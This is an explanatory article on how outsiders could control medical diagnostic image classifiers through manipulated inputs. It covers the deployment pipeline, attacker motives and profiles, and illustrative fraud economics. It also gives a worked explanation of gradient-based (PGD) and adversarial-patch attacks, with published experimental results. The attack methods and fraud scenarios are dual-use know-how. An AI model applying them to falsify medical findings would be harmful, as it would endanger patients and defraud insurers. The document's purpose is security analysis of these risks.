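# Security risks of outsiders controlling diagnostic AI through manipulated inputs

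## How diagnostic classifiers are deployed and what control through inputs means

A diagnostic classifier is a trained model that turns a medical image or signal into a finding, a score or a yes/no decision. Hospitals, screening programmes and primary-care clinics run these classifiers on chest X-rays, mammograms, photographs of the retina and recordings of the heart. The output depends on the input file, so anyone who can alter the file has some influence over the finding, even without access to the model or the computer that runs it. Computer scientists first saw this problem in spam filters, where senders changed spellings and added harmless words to get their messages through, and later in image recognition. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) extended this work to medicine in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They built classifiers for diabetic eye disease,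 collapsed lung and skin cancer, and caused all three to misclassify altered images.

*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) calls the two phases of a classifier's life training and inference. In training, software uses a large set of labelled images to derive a function from image to label. In inference, the finished model applies that function to new images. Most yes/no classifiers first compute a continuous score, and a cutoff then converts the score into a finding. If the cutoff for pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) is 0.5, an X-ray that scores 0.55 comes back positive and one that scores 0.45 comes back negative. An attacker can therefore hide a collapsed lung by lowering its score from 0.55 to 0.45, without making the lung look healthy. The cutoff is often a business or clinical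 choice, so researchers tend to report a measure that covers all cutoffs. This is usually the AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### From the scanner to the decision

A patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and goes for an X-ray. The hospital operates a classifier that checks X-rays for pneumothorax. Below, "third party" means anyone who neither developed that classifier nor belongs to the organisation that operates it.

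The radiographer positions the patient and the machine exposes the detector. Before any file exists, the patient, or anyone else who can place an object in the beam or reach the detector, can change what the image will contain. The detector sends its readings to an acquisition workstation, which processes them into a viewable image, attaches the patient's name and the type of examination, and packages everything as DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images. The manufacturer's service engineers may have access to the imaging machine and the workstation, in person or remotely.

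The workstation then sends the image across the hospital network to the PACS, the system that stores medical images and sends them to the people and software that read them. An intruder on a poorly protected network could alter the image in transit or in storage. The company that maintains or hosts the PACS has legitimate access, as does any outside clinic whose earlier images of the same patient the hospital has imported.

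A copy of the image goes from the PACS to the classifier, which often runs somewhere else. In a mammography product described in a device summary that Innolitics published, software on the hospital's premises forwards the images, software in the cloud analyses them, and a DICOM result file returns to the PACS after 3.35 minutes on average. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes a similar design for an eye-screening product, with a program on the clinic's computer, a web service with a database, and a separate analysis system on the server side. A chest X-ray classifier can use the same layout. Each hand-over may involve another company, such as the maker of the forwarding software or the owner of the data centre. A firm that only relays the images is a third party, but a classifier developer that also runs the cloud service is not.

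The point on this route where an image is altered determines who receives the altered version. Changing the image before it reaches the PACS, or inside it, affects both the radiologist and the classifier. If someone changes only the forwarded copy, the radiologist still has the unaltered original, and anyone who compares the two versions could find the difference.

The result goes to the radiologist, who reads the X-ray and writes a report, and the emergency physician acts on that report. Someone could tamper with the result file or the report at this stage too, since both are data. But editing the result does not count as controlling the classifier, because it overwrites a finding that the classifier gave correctly.

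Weeks later the hospital may send the same image to an insurer to support a claim, or to the sponsor of a clinical trial. If the insurer runs its own classifier on the images it receives, it has no control over what happened to the file before it arrived. Under the definition, a clinic is an insider to the software it operates but an outsider to its insurer's, so the same employee can be either, depending on whose classifier processes the file. The clinic can reach the insurer's classifier without breaking in, because it ordinarily supplies the input.

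### Four uses, and how much depends on the output

The damage a false finding can do depends on who or what checks it, and in autonomous diagnosis nobody does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first autonomous diagnostic device, IDx-DR, in April 2018. It screens people with diabetes for damage to the retina and, according to Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* (2018), does not need a clinician to also interpret the image or the result. As Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* explains, a doctor uploads photographs of the retinas to a cloud server, and the software advises either referring the patient to an eye specialist or screening again later. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *SoK*, a review of attacks on medical AI, that the FDA has restricted recently approved devices to assisting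 professionals, but this cannot be a general rule while IDx-DR is on the market.

Europe has gone further in radiology. In 2022, Oxipit's ChestLink obtained a CE mark, which allows a product to enter the European market. It issues final reports on chest X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence, and Oxipit expected it to automate 15 to 40 percent of daily reporting (Fischer, 2022, *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*). Researchers in the Copenhagen region found a smaller share. In their test, the software cleared 120 of the 429 X-rays that radiologists had judged normal, or 7.8 percent of all examinations (AuntMinnie, *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*). In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara won European clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins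 world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Both products send images they rate as abnormal to a radiologist, who can correct a false result, so an attacker can avoid human review only by forcing a false normal result.

Under the FDA's *Product Classification*, triage software identifies urgent images for a clinician to review first and passes on nothing else from its analysis. A radiologist still reads every image, so a false negative delays the diagnosis rather than preventing it, though with a collapsed lung the delay can matter a great deal. The mammography product in the summary from Innolitics marks an estimated 6.4 percent of examinations and catches 84.4 percent of the suspicious ones. If an attacker suppressed a mark, the examination would stay in the ordinary queue with the other 94 percent, where it would not stand out.

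Software assists clinicians who read medical images in two main ways. Detection aids direct their attention to parts of an image that may show an abnormality, according to the FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), while diagnostic aids describe how suspicious a lesion is. The federal rule on diagnostic aids, in the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, leaves decisions about diagnosis and treatment to the clinical user. But it also requires manufacturers to show that the software improves readers' performance, which is possible only if readers sometimes change their judgement because of it. Diagnostic aids are therefore designed to have some influence on readers, and a false output can influence them too.

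Newer products may increase that influence. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted breakthrough designation to software that drafts the text of chest X-ray reports (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). The designation gives the software priority in review but does not permit its sale. A radiologist who starts from a finished draft probably relies on the software more than one who starts from a mark on the image.

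Checks by payers and trial sponsors don't fit this scale well, because the money depends entirely on an output that may have no effect on the patient's care. Finlayson and colleagues predicted in 2018 that insurers would require an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before paying, and that drug regulators would accept algorithmic readings of images as evidence that a treatment works. These predictions are not evidence that insurers or sponsors now work this way.

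The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counts 1,230 of them (76 percent) in radiology and 154 in the next largest category, cardiovascular devices. The FDA authorised 18 of the listed devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. The total is only a rough guide to the number of diagnostic classifiers. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and does not consider it comprehensive, so some devices are missing. Some listed devices, such as a planning tool for vascular imaging, do not diagnose anything. A listed device may also be in use at hundreds of hospitals or at none.

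### The vocabulary of attacks

An *adversarial input* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier give a wrong output, often with no change a person would notice. For example, a classifier might label a chest X-ray normal after faint changes to its pixels, although a radiologist still sees the collapsed lung. Accidental errors caused by a noisy scanner or a badly trained model are a separate problem. Finlayson and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as occupying a small region among all possible images, which an attacker has to search for, and add that random noise does not undo them.

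A *targeted attack* makes a classifier produce an output the attacker has chosen. For example, a clinic could alter a photograph of a harmless mole so that an insurer's classifier labels it "melanoma".

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attack requires full knowledge of the model, including its numerical weights. An engineer who has kept a copy of a hospital's pneumothorax model could make one. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model, like a clinic that can only submit retinal photographs and read the results. Chang and colleagues divide black-box attacks further, by whether the attacker receives the classifier's confidence scores or only the final label. Scores are more useful because they show whether a small change has moved the image closer to the cutoff, even if the label hasn't changed. Their review also uses "gray-box" for intermediate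 cases, such as when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

An attacker without access to the real model can practise on a *surrogate model*, which the attacker trains or obtains as a stand-in. For example, someone could train a pneumothorax classifier at home on a public collection of chest X-rays. *Transfer* occurs when an adversarial input built on the surrogate also works against a different model, such as the hospital's classifier. Finlayson and colleagues had reason to expect transfer in medicine because nearly all the successful published systems of the time had adapted one of a few standard networks, already trained on everyday photographs, to a medical task. If attacker and manufacturer start from the same network, their models may well share weaknesses. That was the state of published research in 2018, and a commercial product of 2026 may be built quite differently.

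### Other ways to corrupt a classifier

Control through inputs happens at inference and does not change the model. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips altered or mislabelled images into the training set, and the resulting fault affects every hospital that installs the finished model. Model theft means copying the model or reconstructing it from its outputs. Theft does not change any patient's finding, but a thief who has the weights can then mount white-box attacks. An intruder who takes over the server can replace the model or rewrite its results, but must first break into that machine.

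Backdoor attacks are only partly control through inputs. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model reacts to a particular mark, and later adds the mark to an image to trigger the reaction. This requires access to both the training data and the input images, which few outsiders have.

When someone manipulates only the input, the model file and the software remain as the developer delivered them, so a security check for changes to either will not detect the manipulation.

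A cruder way to control a finding is to submit another patient's image. The classifier then correctly reads an image of the wrong person. Finlayson and colleagues argue that this fraud is easier to catch than an adversarial input. Retinal photographs, X-rays and pictures of skin are often as individual as fingerprints, so a payer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search past claims for the same body under another name. An adversarial input passes both comparisons because it is the patient's own image with slight changes. Where a payer makes no such comparisons, an adversarial input loses this advantage, and a fraudster has little reason to use anything subtler than a swapped image.

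### Three degrees of control

Attackers can have different degrees of control over a classifier. Here, *f(x)* is the finding the classifier returns on image *x*, and *δ* is the alteration the attacker adds.

At the lowest degree of control, the attacker can make a product unreliable by causing random errors. For some images, *f(x + δ)* differs from the correct finding, but the attacker cannot predict which images will be misclassified or what the classifier will return instead.

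At the next degree of control, the attacker forces a single output, so that *f(x + δ) = t* for nearly every image, where *t* is a finding chosen in advance. For example, nearly every chest X-ray that passes through the altered channel is classified as "normal", whatever the state of the lungs.

At the highest degree of control, the attacker chooses a separate output *t* for each patient and can also leave an image alone. For example, the attacker can have one claimant's mole classified as melanoma and leave the next claimant's result unchanged. The attacker must know which patient each file belongs to and be able to treat the files differently. A clinic that prepares its own claims can do this easily, but a person who has stuck something to a detector cannot.

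Experiments do not always show how much control an attacker has. If a classifier can return only two findings, any error on a single image produces the other finding, so a random error looks the same as one the attacker chose. Telling them apart requires results from many images. An attacker who can reliably flip the answer in both directions, and who knows what the classifier would have returned without interference, can control the findings case by case by flipping the unwanted answers and leaving the rest.

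Average measures can hide this difference. If an attack lowers a classifier's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.5, the scores no longer distinguish diseased cases from healthy ones, but the attack could have either scrambled the scores or given every patient the same one. An AUROC close to 0, by contrast, means that diseased cases almost always score below healthy ones. To produce that result, an attack has to shift the two groups differently, for instance by lowering the scores of diseased cases and leaving those of healthy cases unchanged.

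## Who could gain from controlling a classifier, and what access they have

A clinic that can choose each patient's finding still needs a reason to choose a false one. Usually the reason is that the finding will lead an insurer to pay a claim, a regulator to approve a drug, or a hospital to move a patient up a waiting list. Researchers study such reasons through threat analysis, in which they list the people who can alter an input, estimate what each would gain, and ask whether each has the means to do it. This can show that an attack is possible and would benefit the attacker, but not that anyone has made one. It also tends to overstate the danger, because a researcher can think up a motive without risk, while a fraudster who acts on it risks prison. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued that health care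 was a plausible place for adversarial inputs to come into real use, but acknowledged that nobody had yet found an advanced attack there.

### The argument from incentives

Finlayson and colleagues first argued that people have financial reasons to manipulate medical classifiers in 2018, in the preprint that reported their attacks on three classifiers. They note that the United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, or 17.8 percent of its economy, and cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Insurers often decide what to pay from the diagnosis codes on a claim, so clinics have a reason to choose codes with the insurer's software in mind. Some bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed, a practice called upcoding. Others use only accurate codes but choose the ones more likely to be paid. According to the 2019 article, the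 Endocrine Society advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It recommended billing for the component conditions, such as high blood pressure, instead.

In their 2019 article, Finlayson and colleagues take these habits as a sign that the incentives for more sophisticated attacks may already exist. That is a reasonable inference about motive, but such attacks are harder to excuse. A doctor accused of upcoding can plead a mistake or a difference of judgement, which is not a plausible defence for adding computed noise to a photograph. Finlayson and colleagues call that overt fraud. They also describe an intermediate case, in which rotating an image to a particular angle can be enough to change a classifier's answer. A dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle, so a doctor who would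 never run attack software might still take several photographs and send the one most likely to win approval.

The rest of the argument is that medical classifiers are easy to attack. Specialists often disagree about the correct diagnosis, so a human reviewer would see nothing clearly wrong if an attacker altered only borderline images. *AI-Driven Transformation of Dental Benefits* (2021) describes the same problem in dental insurance, where clinicians who review the same radiograph often reach different views. Medical images are also highly standardised. Hospitals take chest X-rays in set positions and at set exposures, so an alteration has to work under only one set of conditions, whereas an altered road sign has to fool a self-driving car from many distances and in changing light. The shared network designs that make transfer likely are another weakness. Finlayson and colleagues expected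 manufacturers to publish their designs because medicine relies on peer review, and that would help an attacker build a good surrogate model.

Their last point is that hospitals are slow to change their software. As late as 2013, most US hospitals still recorded diagnoses with a coding system from 1978, although its successor had existed since 1990. Converting could cost a large centre up to $20 million. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain that a defender who sees the attacker's method first can train the model against it, but one whose model is already fixed has to withstand whatever attackers devise later. Slow updates prolong that disadvantage. But the coding system is a weak comparison for many current products, because thousands of hospitals and insurers had to change codes together, while a developer that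 runs its classifier in the cloud can replace the model on its own servers.

### Scenarios for fraud and other motives

Under the fee-for-service model, US dermatologists earn more when they perform more procedures. One in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that, to prevent unnecessary surgery, an insurer might refuse to pay for removing a mole unless its own classifier confirms from a photograph that the surgery is needed. A dishonest dermatologist could then add adversarial noise to photographs of borderline moles to get the operations approved. The insurer would lose money, and patients would undergo surgery they don't need.

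In the preprint's drug-trial scenario, a regulator requires a classifier to measure tumour burden, the amount of cancer visible on a scan. The company running the trial supplies the scans. If it altered only those taken after treatment, the drug would appear to shrink tumours, and publishing the images would not expose the fraud. Much more money is at stake than in dermatology. A study cited in the preprint found a median revenue of $1.67 billion for cancer drugs four years after approval. But scans from a large trial come from many patients and often from several hospitals, so the fraud would probably need more accomplices than a single dermatologist would.

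An insurer could also be the attacker. If official guidelines obliged it to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirmed diabetic damage to the retina, it could alter mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualified. This works only if the insurer handles the images before they reach the classifier and somebody else operates the classifier.

Some attackers might believe they were helping. According to the 2019 article, insurers had begun to use risk scores to refuse opioid prescriptions, and a doctor convinced that a patient badly needed the drug could add phrases to the record that lower the score. That example involves text, but a doctor could alter an image for the same reason. In another hypothetical example from the article, trial staff "adjust" a borderline result for a product they think will save lives. Heavier fines may do little to deter people who don't expect to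 profit.

### Four attacker profiles

Chang and colleagues classify attackers on medical AI by identity, knowledge, capability and goal. Their review names five groups:

- Patients usually have no direct access to a hospital's software, but with telemedicine they supply some of the data themselves. A patient might want a false negative to avoid the stigma of a disease, or a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list.
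- Medical practitioners can submit inputs and see the results, and sometimes an explanation of them as well. They might want to justify unnecessary treatment or defraud an insurer.
- Companies that provide the model as a service may have full knowledge of it. Researchers usually assume that these companies leave the model's results intact but might look at private data.
- Outside healthcare organisations such as insurers may have the strongest financial motive. They have little access or knowledge, so Chang and colleagues expect them to work with someone else.
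- Cybercriminals and business competitors have different aims. A competitor may want to discredit a product and can use its expertise to build a good surrogate. Criminals typically shut a service down for ransom or steal patient data.

The review lists attacker capabilities that include controlling the training data, the model itself or the inputs to the finished model, querying the model, and seeing its explanations. To control a classifier through its inputs, an attacker needs only to control the inputs, though querying the model makes this easier. Attackers' goals include causing wrong outputs, extracting private data, disrupting the service, making its results unfair and corrupting its explanations. Only attacks that cause wrong outputs are relevant here, which excludes much of what Chang and colleagues expect from cybercriminals.

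Grouping attackers by where they reach the input is more useful than grouping them by who they are, because the same attacker can have different access in different settings. An insurer might need an accomplice to reach a hospital's classifier, for example, but it needs none if the images already pass through its own systems. Grouping by point of access gives four profiles.

| Profile | Access to the input | Likely knowledge of the classifier | Motive |
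|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter: supplies the input and gains from the output | Prepares each file and can treat every patient differently | Black-box, with some feedback from approvals and refusals | Payment, a favourable trial result, or treatment for a patient |
| Intruder: has broken into the systems between the scanner and the classifier | Files that the breached system stores or carries, until someone closes the breach | Black-box at first, more if the breach exposes the model | Ransom, or discrediting a competitor's product |
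| Intermediary: legitimately relays or processes inputs | Every file that passes through its service | From almost none to gray-box, depending on its role | Lower payouts, if its income depends on the findings |
| Capture-side attacker: alters the sensor, the scene or the signal before recording | Whatever the sensor records, often with one alteration for all patients | Usually black-box, helped by a surrogate model | The submitter's motives, or sabotage |

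One person can fit two profiles, as both the submitter of an image and someone who controls its capture. Finlayson and colleagues describe an ophthalmologist who fixes a printed pattern to the camera lens so that an outside company's classifier finds disease in every eye. This requires no tampering with files, but a clinic where every patient appears to have eye disease would soon attract attention. A patient who photographs a mole at home in flattering light also fits both profiles, but only that patient's result is at stake.

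The attackers with the widest access don't necessarily have the strongest motives. An intruder in a hospital archive could alter thousands of images, but would earn nothing from the changed findings without revealing them and demanding payment, and shutting the system down is a more direct threat. A company that relays images also has wide access, but it would risk its contracts and would gain from false findings only if someone paid it according to the results. A submitter reaches fewer images, but has a direct financial interest in the findings and ordinary permission to send the files.

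### What a dishonest clinic could earn

A simple calculation shows when fraud by a submitter would pay. All the figures are illustrative. A clinic sends an insurer 1,000 borderline cases a year and makes a profit of $500 on each procedure the insurer approves. The insurer's classifier normally approves 40 percent of them. With adversarial inputs, it approves 90 percent. The clinic's extra profit is

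1,000 × (0.90 − 0.40) × $500 = $250,000 a year.

Suppose that an exposed clinic pays a penalty of $2 million, and call the yearly chance of exposure *p*. The expected penalty is *p* × $2 million, so the fraud pays on average only if

*p* < $250,000 / $2,000,000 = 12.5 percent.

If the clinic also had to repay the year's extra profit, the limit would fall to about 11 percent. The result depends heavily on how strict the insurer's classifier already is. If it already approved 80 percent of these cases, adversarial inputs would add only $50,000, and the fraud would be profitable only if the chance of exposure were below 2.5 percent. This fraud is most attractive where a classifier refuses many cases that a doctor could plausibly defend.

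The timing of audits also affects whether fraud is profitable. If the insurer has a 12.5 percent chance of catching the clinic each year, it has about a 49 percent chance of catching it within five years. But if it audits only once, at the end of the five years, the clinic will have gained $1.25 million by then. With the penalty still at $2 million, the fraud pays even if the audit has a 60 percent chance of exposing it. A penalty that grows with the number of false claims would remove the clinic's advantage from a late audit. Prison and the loss of a medical licence are hard to express in dollars, but for many doctors they probably outweigh the money.

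The calculation also exposes a weakness in the dermatology scenario. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the fraud could continue indefinitely because human reviewers would find it nearly impossible to detect alterations to borderline images. That may be true of each image, but an insurer could still notice a clinic whose approval rate jumps from 40 to 90 percent. To avoid attention, the clinic might settle for 55 percent. Its gain would then be $75,000, and the fraud would pay only if the chance of exposure stayed below 3.75 percent.

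### Simpler ways to the same result

Most research on adversarial inputs concerns changes too small to notice, but Gilmer and colleagues doubt that real attackers are so constrained. They rank attackers by how freely each can choose the input. The most constrained attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that no human can detect. Others may make visible changes as long as the content survives. For example, people who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright detection, and viewers accept the obvious changes because they want to see the fight. Less constrained attackers can supply any input that looks genuine, and the least constrained can supply any input at all.

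An insurer that receives a single photograph of a mole from a clinic has no original to compare it with, so the clinic can make much larger changes than those in most laboratory attacks, provided the result still looks like a photograph of skin. An intruder who alters only the copy that goes to a hospital's classifier has less freedom, because the PACS still holds the original. Gilmer and colleagues also suggest asking, for any proposed threat, whether the attacker could reach the same goal more easily without making the model err. If so, research on adversarial inputs may be missing what matters for that system's security. A clinic can often reach its goal by exaggerating the symptoms in its notes or billing for a service it never provided.

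Experience in other fields supports their doubts. Many laboratory attacks compute a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to move the model's score fastest. Apruzzese and colleagues titled a 2022 paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", and according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify a real attacker who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that simple changes requiring no knowledge of the model are more practical against software that watches computer networks for intrusions, because outsiders cannot see inside these models and have no ordinary way to query them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a catalogue kept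 by the research organisation MITRE. In some cases, academics had attacked working products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

This evidence applies only partly to medical claims. An insurer's system is meant to receive files from outsiders and reply, so a clinic can learn from each decision, whereas network monitoring software is not meant to answer outsiders. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence, because a successful attack on a borderline image leaves little to find. Still, fraudulent doctors are sometimes taken to court, and if altered images were common, those cases would probably have revealed some.

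Finlayson and colleagues accept that fraudsters would start with something simpler, and in 2019 they described how the methods might escalate. In their scenario, a clinic first submits photographs of other patients' moles, and the insurer responds by checking that each image belongs to the right patient. The clinic then turns to adversarial inputs, which keep the patient's identity intact. If a swapped image carries a 10 percent yearly chance of exposure for the illustrative clinic and an adversarial input carries 2 percent, switching reduces the expected yearly penalty from $200,000 to $40,000. The clinic would therefore gain by switching if the adversarial method added less than $160,000 a year to its costs.

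Some insurers may already look for swapped images. In Delta Dental's *The intelligent future of dental insurance*, the insurer's chief dental officer, Daniel Croley, describes software that can recognise an X-ray submitted the year before for another patient. He calls fraud detection one of the leading uses of AI in dentistry, but the article gives no figures on how often the software catches anyone. Still, it suggests that submitting another patient's image is becoming riskier, which is a premise of the escalation argument.

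But an identity check only stops people from sending another patient's image. A dentist could still send an old X-ray of the same patient, taken before an earlier treatment, and a dermatologist could photograph a different mole on the same arm. Adversarial inputs would become the easiest method left only if the payer also checked each image's date and exact site and verified the written notes.

### Whether payers now require a classifier's confirmation

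The dermatology scenario depends on the 2018 prediction that insurers would require a classifier to confirm certain diagnoses. A recent US programme is similar in some respects. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance programme Medicare, launched a pilot called WISeR in six states. Private companies review requests for selected treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS invited these companies to use AI. Doctors who don't request approval in advance face a review before Medicare pays.

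Images do reach these companies. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* tells doctors to include recent notes and, as needed, relevant laboratory or imaging results, and the American College of Radiology's *WISeR Model Checklist* reminds them to attach properly labelled imaging studies. But the companies have to decide whether a request meets Medicare's coverage rules, and they could do this with software that reads only the notes and the radiologist's report, leaving the images to a human. WISeR shows that automated review has reached Medicare payments, but it does not fulfil the prediction.

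The reviews affect doctors' income. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a comparison of the six states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. Patients received 15 percent fewer steroid injections than expected, and use of the other targeted services fell by nearly 20 percent. The gap narrowed after the first three months, and the researchers cannot yet say whether the treatments patients did not receive were wasteful or necessary.

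If a company did use a classifier on images, several of WISeR's rules would matter to a dishonest submitter. CMS wants automatic approvals "wherever possible", but a human clinician must review every refusal. A false approval could therefore pass without anyone looking at the image. Doctors may also resubmit a refused request as often as they like, so they could use resubmissions to test altered inputs. Testing this way would be slow, because an answer can take three days and a clinician examines each failed attempt. CMS also plans to exempt doctors from review for a time once enough of their requests have succeeded, so a clinic that altered images to earn an exemption could then stop altering them.

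How files reach the reviewing company limits what an attacker can do. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), doctors can send requests by fax, post or electronic systems, either directly to the company or through one of Medicare's regional contractors, which forwards them. Faint changes to pixels would probably not survive a fax machine, but a file uploaded through a web portal might keep them. The regional contractors have access to the files but little motive to alter them, since Medicare pays them for the cost of their own reviews. The reviewing companies do have a motive, because they receive a share of the money that Medicare saves, but they are insiders who operate the review software and could make it stricter without altering any input. CMS counters this incentive with audits and financial penalties for wrongful refusals. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031,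 though Hanson notes that its current funding law expires on 11 December 2026 and that some members of Congress want to end the pilot.

Dental insurance is closer to the prediction, because software there does examine the images. Overjet, which sells AI to dentists and insurers, says its software checks submissions for more than 350 procedure codes against an insurer's rules on medical necessity and analyses both radiographs and photographs of the mouth. Life Insurance International reports that the company's platform automatically approves claims that meet insurers' guidelines. A different product has screened claims for deep cleaning below the gum line at Delta Dental of Michigan since 2023, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Delta Dental of Michigan Clinicians Confirm NovoHealth Dental AI Achieves Exceptional Accuracy*. The product predicts which claims a clinician would refuse and helps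 the insurer choose which to review. A dentist who could make a doubtful claim look sound to such software might avoid clinician review altogether.

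## Laboratory experiments that alter one image at a time

A clinic that wanted to fool an insurer's classifier would need software that changes the classifier's finding without visibly damaging the image. Researchers have written many such programs. In most of their experiments, they train a classifier on public images, alter each test image separately, and measure how far the classifier's performance falls. When the attacker has the classifier's weights, the attack often succeeds on every image. Results vary much more when the attacker has to work from a surrogate model.

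### Why small changes add up

A typical research classifier receives an image as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in all. Suppose the classifier were linear, so that it multiplied each input value *x* by a fixed weight *w* and added up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

An attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score upwards, and the total shift is

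ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …).

If the mean absolute weight is 0.001, the absolute weights sum to about 150.5, and an ε of 0.02 shifts the score by about 3. Many classifiers turn the score into a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). An attacker who raises the score from −2 to +1 therefore raises the probability from 12 percent to 73 percent, which turns a confident "no" into a "yes". No value has moved by more than 0.02, which is one percent of the range when pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they often do.

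Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the upward and downward pushes mostly cancel out. If all the weights in the example were equally large, random changes of 0.02 would typically shift the score by about 0.008, nearly 400 times less. In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison on real networks by computing adversarial changes to retinal photographs and then shuffling those changes randomly among the pixels. At an ε of 0.02, the original changes cut the classifier's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.44 with one attack method and to 0.56 with another. With the shuffled changes, the AUROC was 0.85 for both methods.

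Real classifiers are not linear, so the argument applies to them only approximately. The usual explanation, which Finlayson and colleagues credit to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, is that deep networks consist largely of parts that behave linearly over short distances. Near any one image, the network therefore acts much like the linear model above, with the gradient in place of the fixed weights. The gradient differs from image to image, so an attacker normally has to compute a new alteration for each one. It also changes as the attacker alters the image, so the better attacks take many small steps.

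### Searching for the right change

The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats a smaller step many times:

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = clip( *xᵢ* + α · sign( ∇*L*( *f*(*xᵢ*), *y* ) ) )

Here *xᵢ* is the altered image after *i* steps, *f* is the classifier and *y* is the correct finding. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from *y*, and ∇*L* is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, and α is the step size. The clip function keeps each pixel within ε of its original value.

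With a step of 0.01 and a limit of 0.02, a pixel that starts at 0.300 moves to 0.310 and then to 0.320 if the gradient stays positive. A third step would take it to 0.330, so the clip function returns it to 0.320. If the gradient later turns negative because other pixels have changed, the pixel moves down again. After about 20 rounds, the program has usually found changes that work together. To force a chosen finding, the attacker replaces *y* with that finding and subtracts the step instead of adding it. For a classifier with only two possible findings, the two versions have the same aim.

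Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's weights, so basic PGD is a white-box attack. An attacker who can see only the classifier's scores can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image, submitting each version and measuring how the scores change. *CoRPA* (2025), a paper on attacks against chest X-ray models, lists two established methods of this kind. Both need repeated queries, which would be impractical for a clinic that waits days for each decision on a claim. That clinic would have to run PGD on a surrogate model and hope that the altered image also fools the target model.

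### Three medical classifiers under attack

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues trained eye, lung and skin classifiers on public data, then attacked them using PGD, both with access to their weights and through a surrogate. The eye classifier detected disease serious enough to refer to a specialist, and the skin classifier separated melanomas from benign moles. All three were versions of ResNet-50, a standard network, pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. Their AUROCs on unaltered images ranged from 0.858 to 0.937, roughly in line with the well-known systems they were modeled on.

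The white-box attack ran 20 steps of PGD on the classifier itself, with an ε of 0.02, and always targeted the wrong answer. The black-box attack ran the same steps on a separately trained ResNet-50, then fed the altered images to the original classifier.

Finlayson and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, which are small, conspicuous patterns pasted onto the image. A program designs each patch by placing it on many training images at random positions and angles and adjusting it to raise the average probability that the classifier assigns to the chosen finding. As a control, they pasted in pieces of the real medical images that the classifier had most confidently assigned to that finding. Each cell below gives accuracy, then AUROC.

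| Input | Diabetic eye disease | Pneumothorax | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0%, 0.910 | 94.9%, 0.937 | 87.6%, 0.858 |
| PGD, white-box | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01%, 0.002 | 15.1%, 0.014 | 37.9%, 0.071 |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5%, 0.828 | 92.1%, 0.539 | 67.5%, 0.482 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 |
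| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9%, 0.000 | 9.7%, 0.004 | 1.4%, 0.000 |

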